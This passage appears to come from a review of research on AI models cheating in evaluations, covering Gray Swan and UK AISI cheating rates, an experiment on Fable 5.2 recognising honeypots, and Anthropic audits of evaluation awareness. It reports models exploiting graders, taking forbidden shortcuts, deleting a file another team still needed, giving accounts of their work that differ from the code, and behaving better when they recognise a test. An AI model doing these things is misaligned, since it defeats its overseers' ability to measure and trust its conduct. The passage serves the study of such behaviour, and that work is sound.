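
The wide range of cheating rates shows that training capable models doesn't inevitably make them cheat often. But each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as a model that cheated occasionally in many of them. A developer whose task resembles that one scenario would see far more cheating from the first model.

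Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also rather broad, covering both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. That is bad work, but it may reflect carelessness more than interest in the score.

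A different test gave higher rates for slightly older models. The UK AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity tasks with set limits and counted any forbidden shortcut as cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.6%, wasn't clearly different from its two predecessors. The tasks and definitions differ too much from Gray Swan's for a comparison to show whether newer models have improved.

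UK AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything forbidden or suspicious. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. Asking a model is therefore an unreliable way to find cheating, at least without the kind of confession training OpenAI used.

### Models that recognize a test

A low cheating rate is less reassuring if the model behaves well because it recognizes the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether telling a model it is being evaluated changes how often it cheats on a honeypot, a task built to tempt it into cheating. The only change was one line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made almost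 no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line tested was the one peralice thought most revealing of several from earlier work. A line about measuring behaviour may simply remind a model that its methods matter, as a request to follow the rules would, rather than prompt it to try to look good. Adding a line that asks for care without mentioning measurement would be one way to tell these explanations apart.

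The line is much weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the grader gap, because here a grader and a user would presumably both prefer honest work. But it shows that a cheating rate can depend heavily on what a model believes about its situation, and Gray Swan's rates could depend on this too.

In a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two models have the same rate on Gray Swan's test. Fable 5.2's rate was near zero in almost every environment. An automatic grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, and peralice at first thought the grader was wrong because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference changed what the solution did. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable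 scorer. From this limited evidence, peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, except where it can recognize a honeypot.

Anthropic's audits indicate that recognizing a test often affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. Investigators with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and an AI judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

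cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the behaviour changed, in either direction or size. A model that recognizes a test might take more care to follow the rules, which would make its results look better than its ordinary conduct. It might also take more risks because it believes that the consequences aren't real, and then its results would look worse. Without that information, a developer can't tell whether a measured cheating rate of 4% is too low or too high as an estimate of what the model does in ordinary use.
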